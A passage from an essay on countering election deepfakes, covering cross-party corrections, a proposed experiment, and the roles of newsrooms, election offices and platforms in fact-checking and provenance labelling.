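Official sources have the same problem. Norden told Hendrix that the federal government had been spreading false information about elections, and that many local election officials would now refuse federal help. The altered photograph of the protester came from a White House account. Advice to rely on official sources is therefore poor unless it names the office and the subject. A county office knows where its polling places are but has no special knowledge of whether a recording of a senator is genuine.

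Corrections from people on the viewer's own side might get around this distrust, but the evidence is indirect. In Little and Nunnari's experiments, an endorsement from a person's own party had more than twice the influence of a favorable reason, but the endorsements concerned ballot propositions, not the authenticity of a video. The warning experiments don't test this idea because they did not vary the party of whoever gave the warning. People can also reject a message from their own side, as when some of Donald Trump's supporters called his concession speech a deepfake.

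There is still a good argument for a correction from the side that would gain from the fake. Democratic officials will probably call an embarrassing clip of a Democrat fake whether it is or not, so their denial is weak evidence. Republican officials have little reason to defend a Democrat. Suppose they call 40% of fake clips fake but only 5% of genuine ones. Their statement should then move a viewer from 50% to 89% sure that the clip is fake. Viewers of both parties can accept this reasoning, and Republican viewers also get the correction from someone they are inclined to trust. The argument doesn't depend on these exact numbers, only on politicians rarely clearing an opponent of something he really did.

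A researcher could test this with a fake that embarrasses a Democrat, followed by a correction from a Republican official, a Democratic official or both together, or by no correction. With 400 supporters of each party in each of the four groups, or 3,200 people, the experiment could detect effects of 0.2 standard deviations within each party. It should also include genuine clips that officials of the politician's own party confirm are real. Such a confirmation might be the best answer to a false denial, because it comes from people who would rather the clip were fake.

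### A newsroom, an election office and a platform

A newsroom's best choice is to check particular clips and publish the evidence, including when a clip turns out to be genuine. In Schiff and colleagues' experiment, a fact-check removed the small gain a politician had made by lying. Publishing the original footage and naming the witnesses also gives readers who distrust the newsroom something they can judge for themselves.

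Such checks also sometimes improve chatbots' answers. After the British fact-checker Full Fact published an article about false AI images of Earth, Grok and one Gemini model used it to give correct answers, though two other Gemini models kept giving wrong ones. Newsrooms should be warier of general stories about the danger of deepfakes, because the gloomy articles in the Dutch experiment lowered trust in journalism without making readers less certain about the images they saw.

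Checking a clip takes a reporter hours, during which the clip keeps spreading, and publishing the check introduces the fake to readers who had never heard of it. Signing the newsroom's own footage with provenance records is also worth doing, but much of the benefit is lost when platforms remove the records.

An election office should keep to what it knows best, which is when, where and how to vote. It can tell voters before the campaign where it will post corrections, and arrange for officials of both parties to sign them. It should leave disputes about candidates' recordings to others, because if it takes sides on one, it could lose the trust of half its voters.

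Even this modest plan needs staff time that many offices lack. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, report that officials need more money, expertise and coordination with AI companies. Norden said that the federal government has withdrawn training and free services that election offices used to rely on. In the Brennan Center's polls, about 30% of election officials report threats, abuse or harassment, so naming officials in a public correction may expose them to more harassment.

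Unlike the other two, platforms can keep provenance records attached to uploaded files and show them to viewers. California has already moved in this direction with a law that, according to Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025), places duties on large platforms and camera makers as well as AI companies. Platforms' labels should describe what is synthetic or misleading about a post, and platforms should not label a post based on a detector's score alone.

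Correcting mistakes would take continuing work. If a tenth of the 9,800 people whose genuine posts the detector mislabeled appealed, and each appeal took ten minutes to review, reviewers would spend about 160 hours per million uploads. The platform would also have to test its labels, which would take less work because it can show them to a randomly chosen half of its users. The test should cover genuine posts as well as fakes, compare supporters of each party, and bring people back after two weeks with new images, as Geissler and colleagues did.
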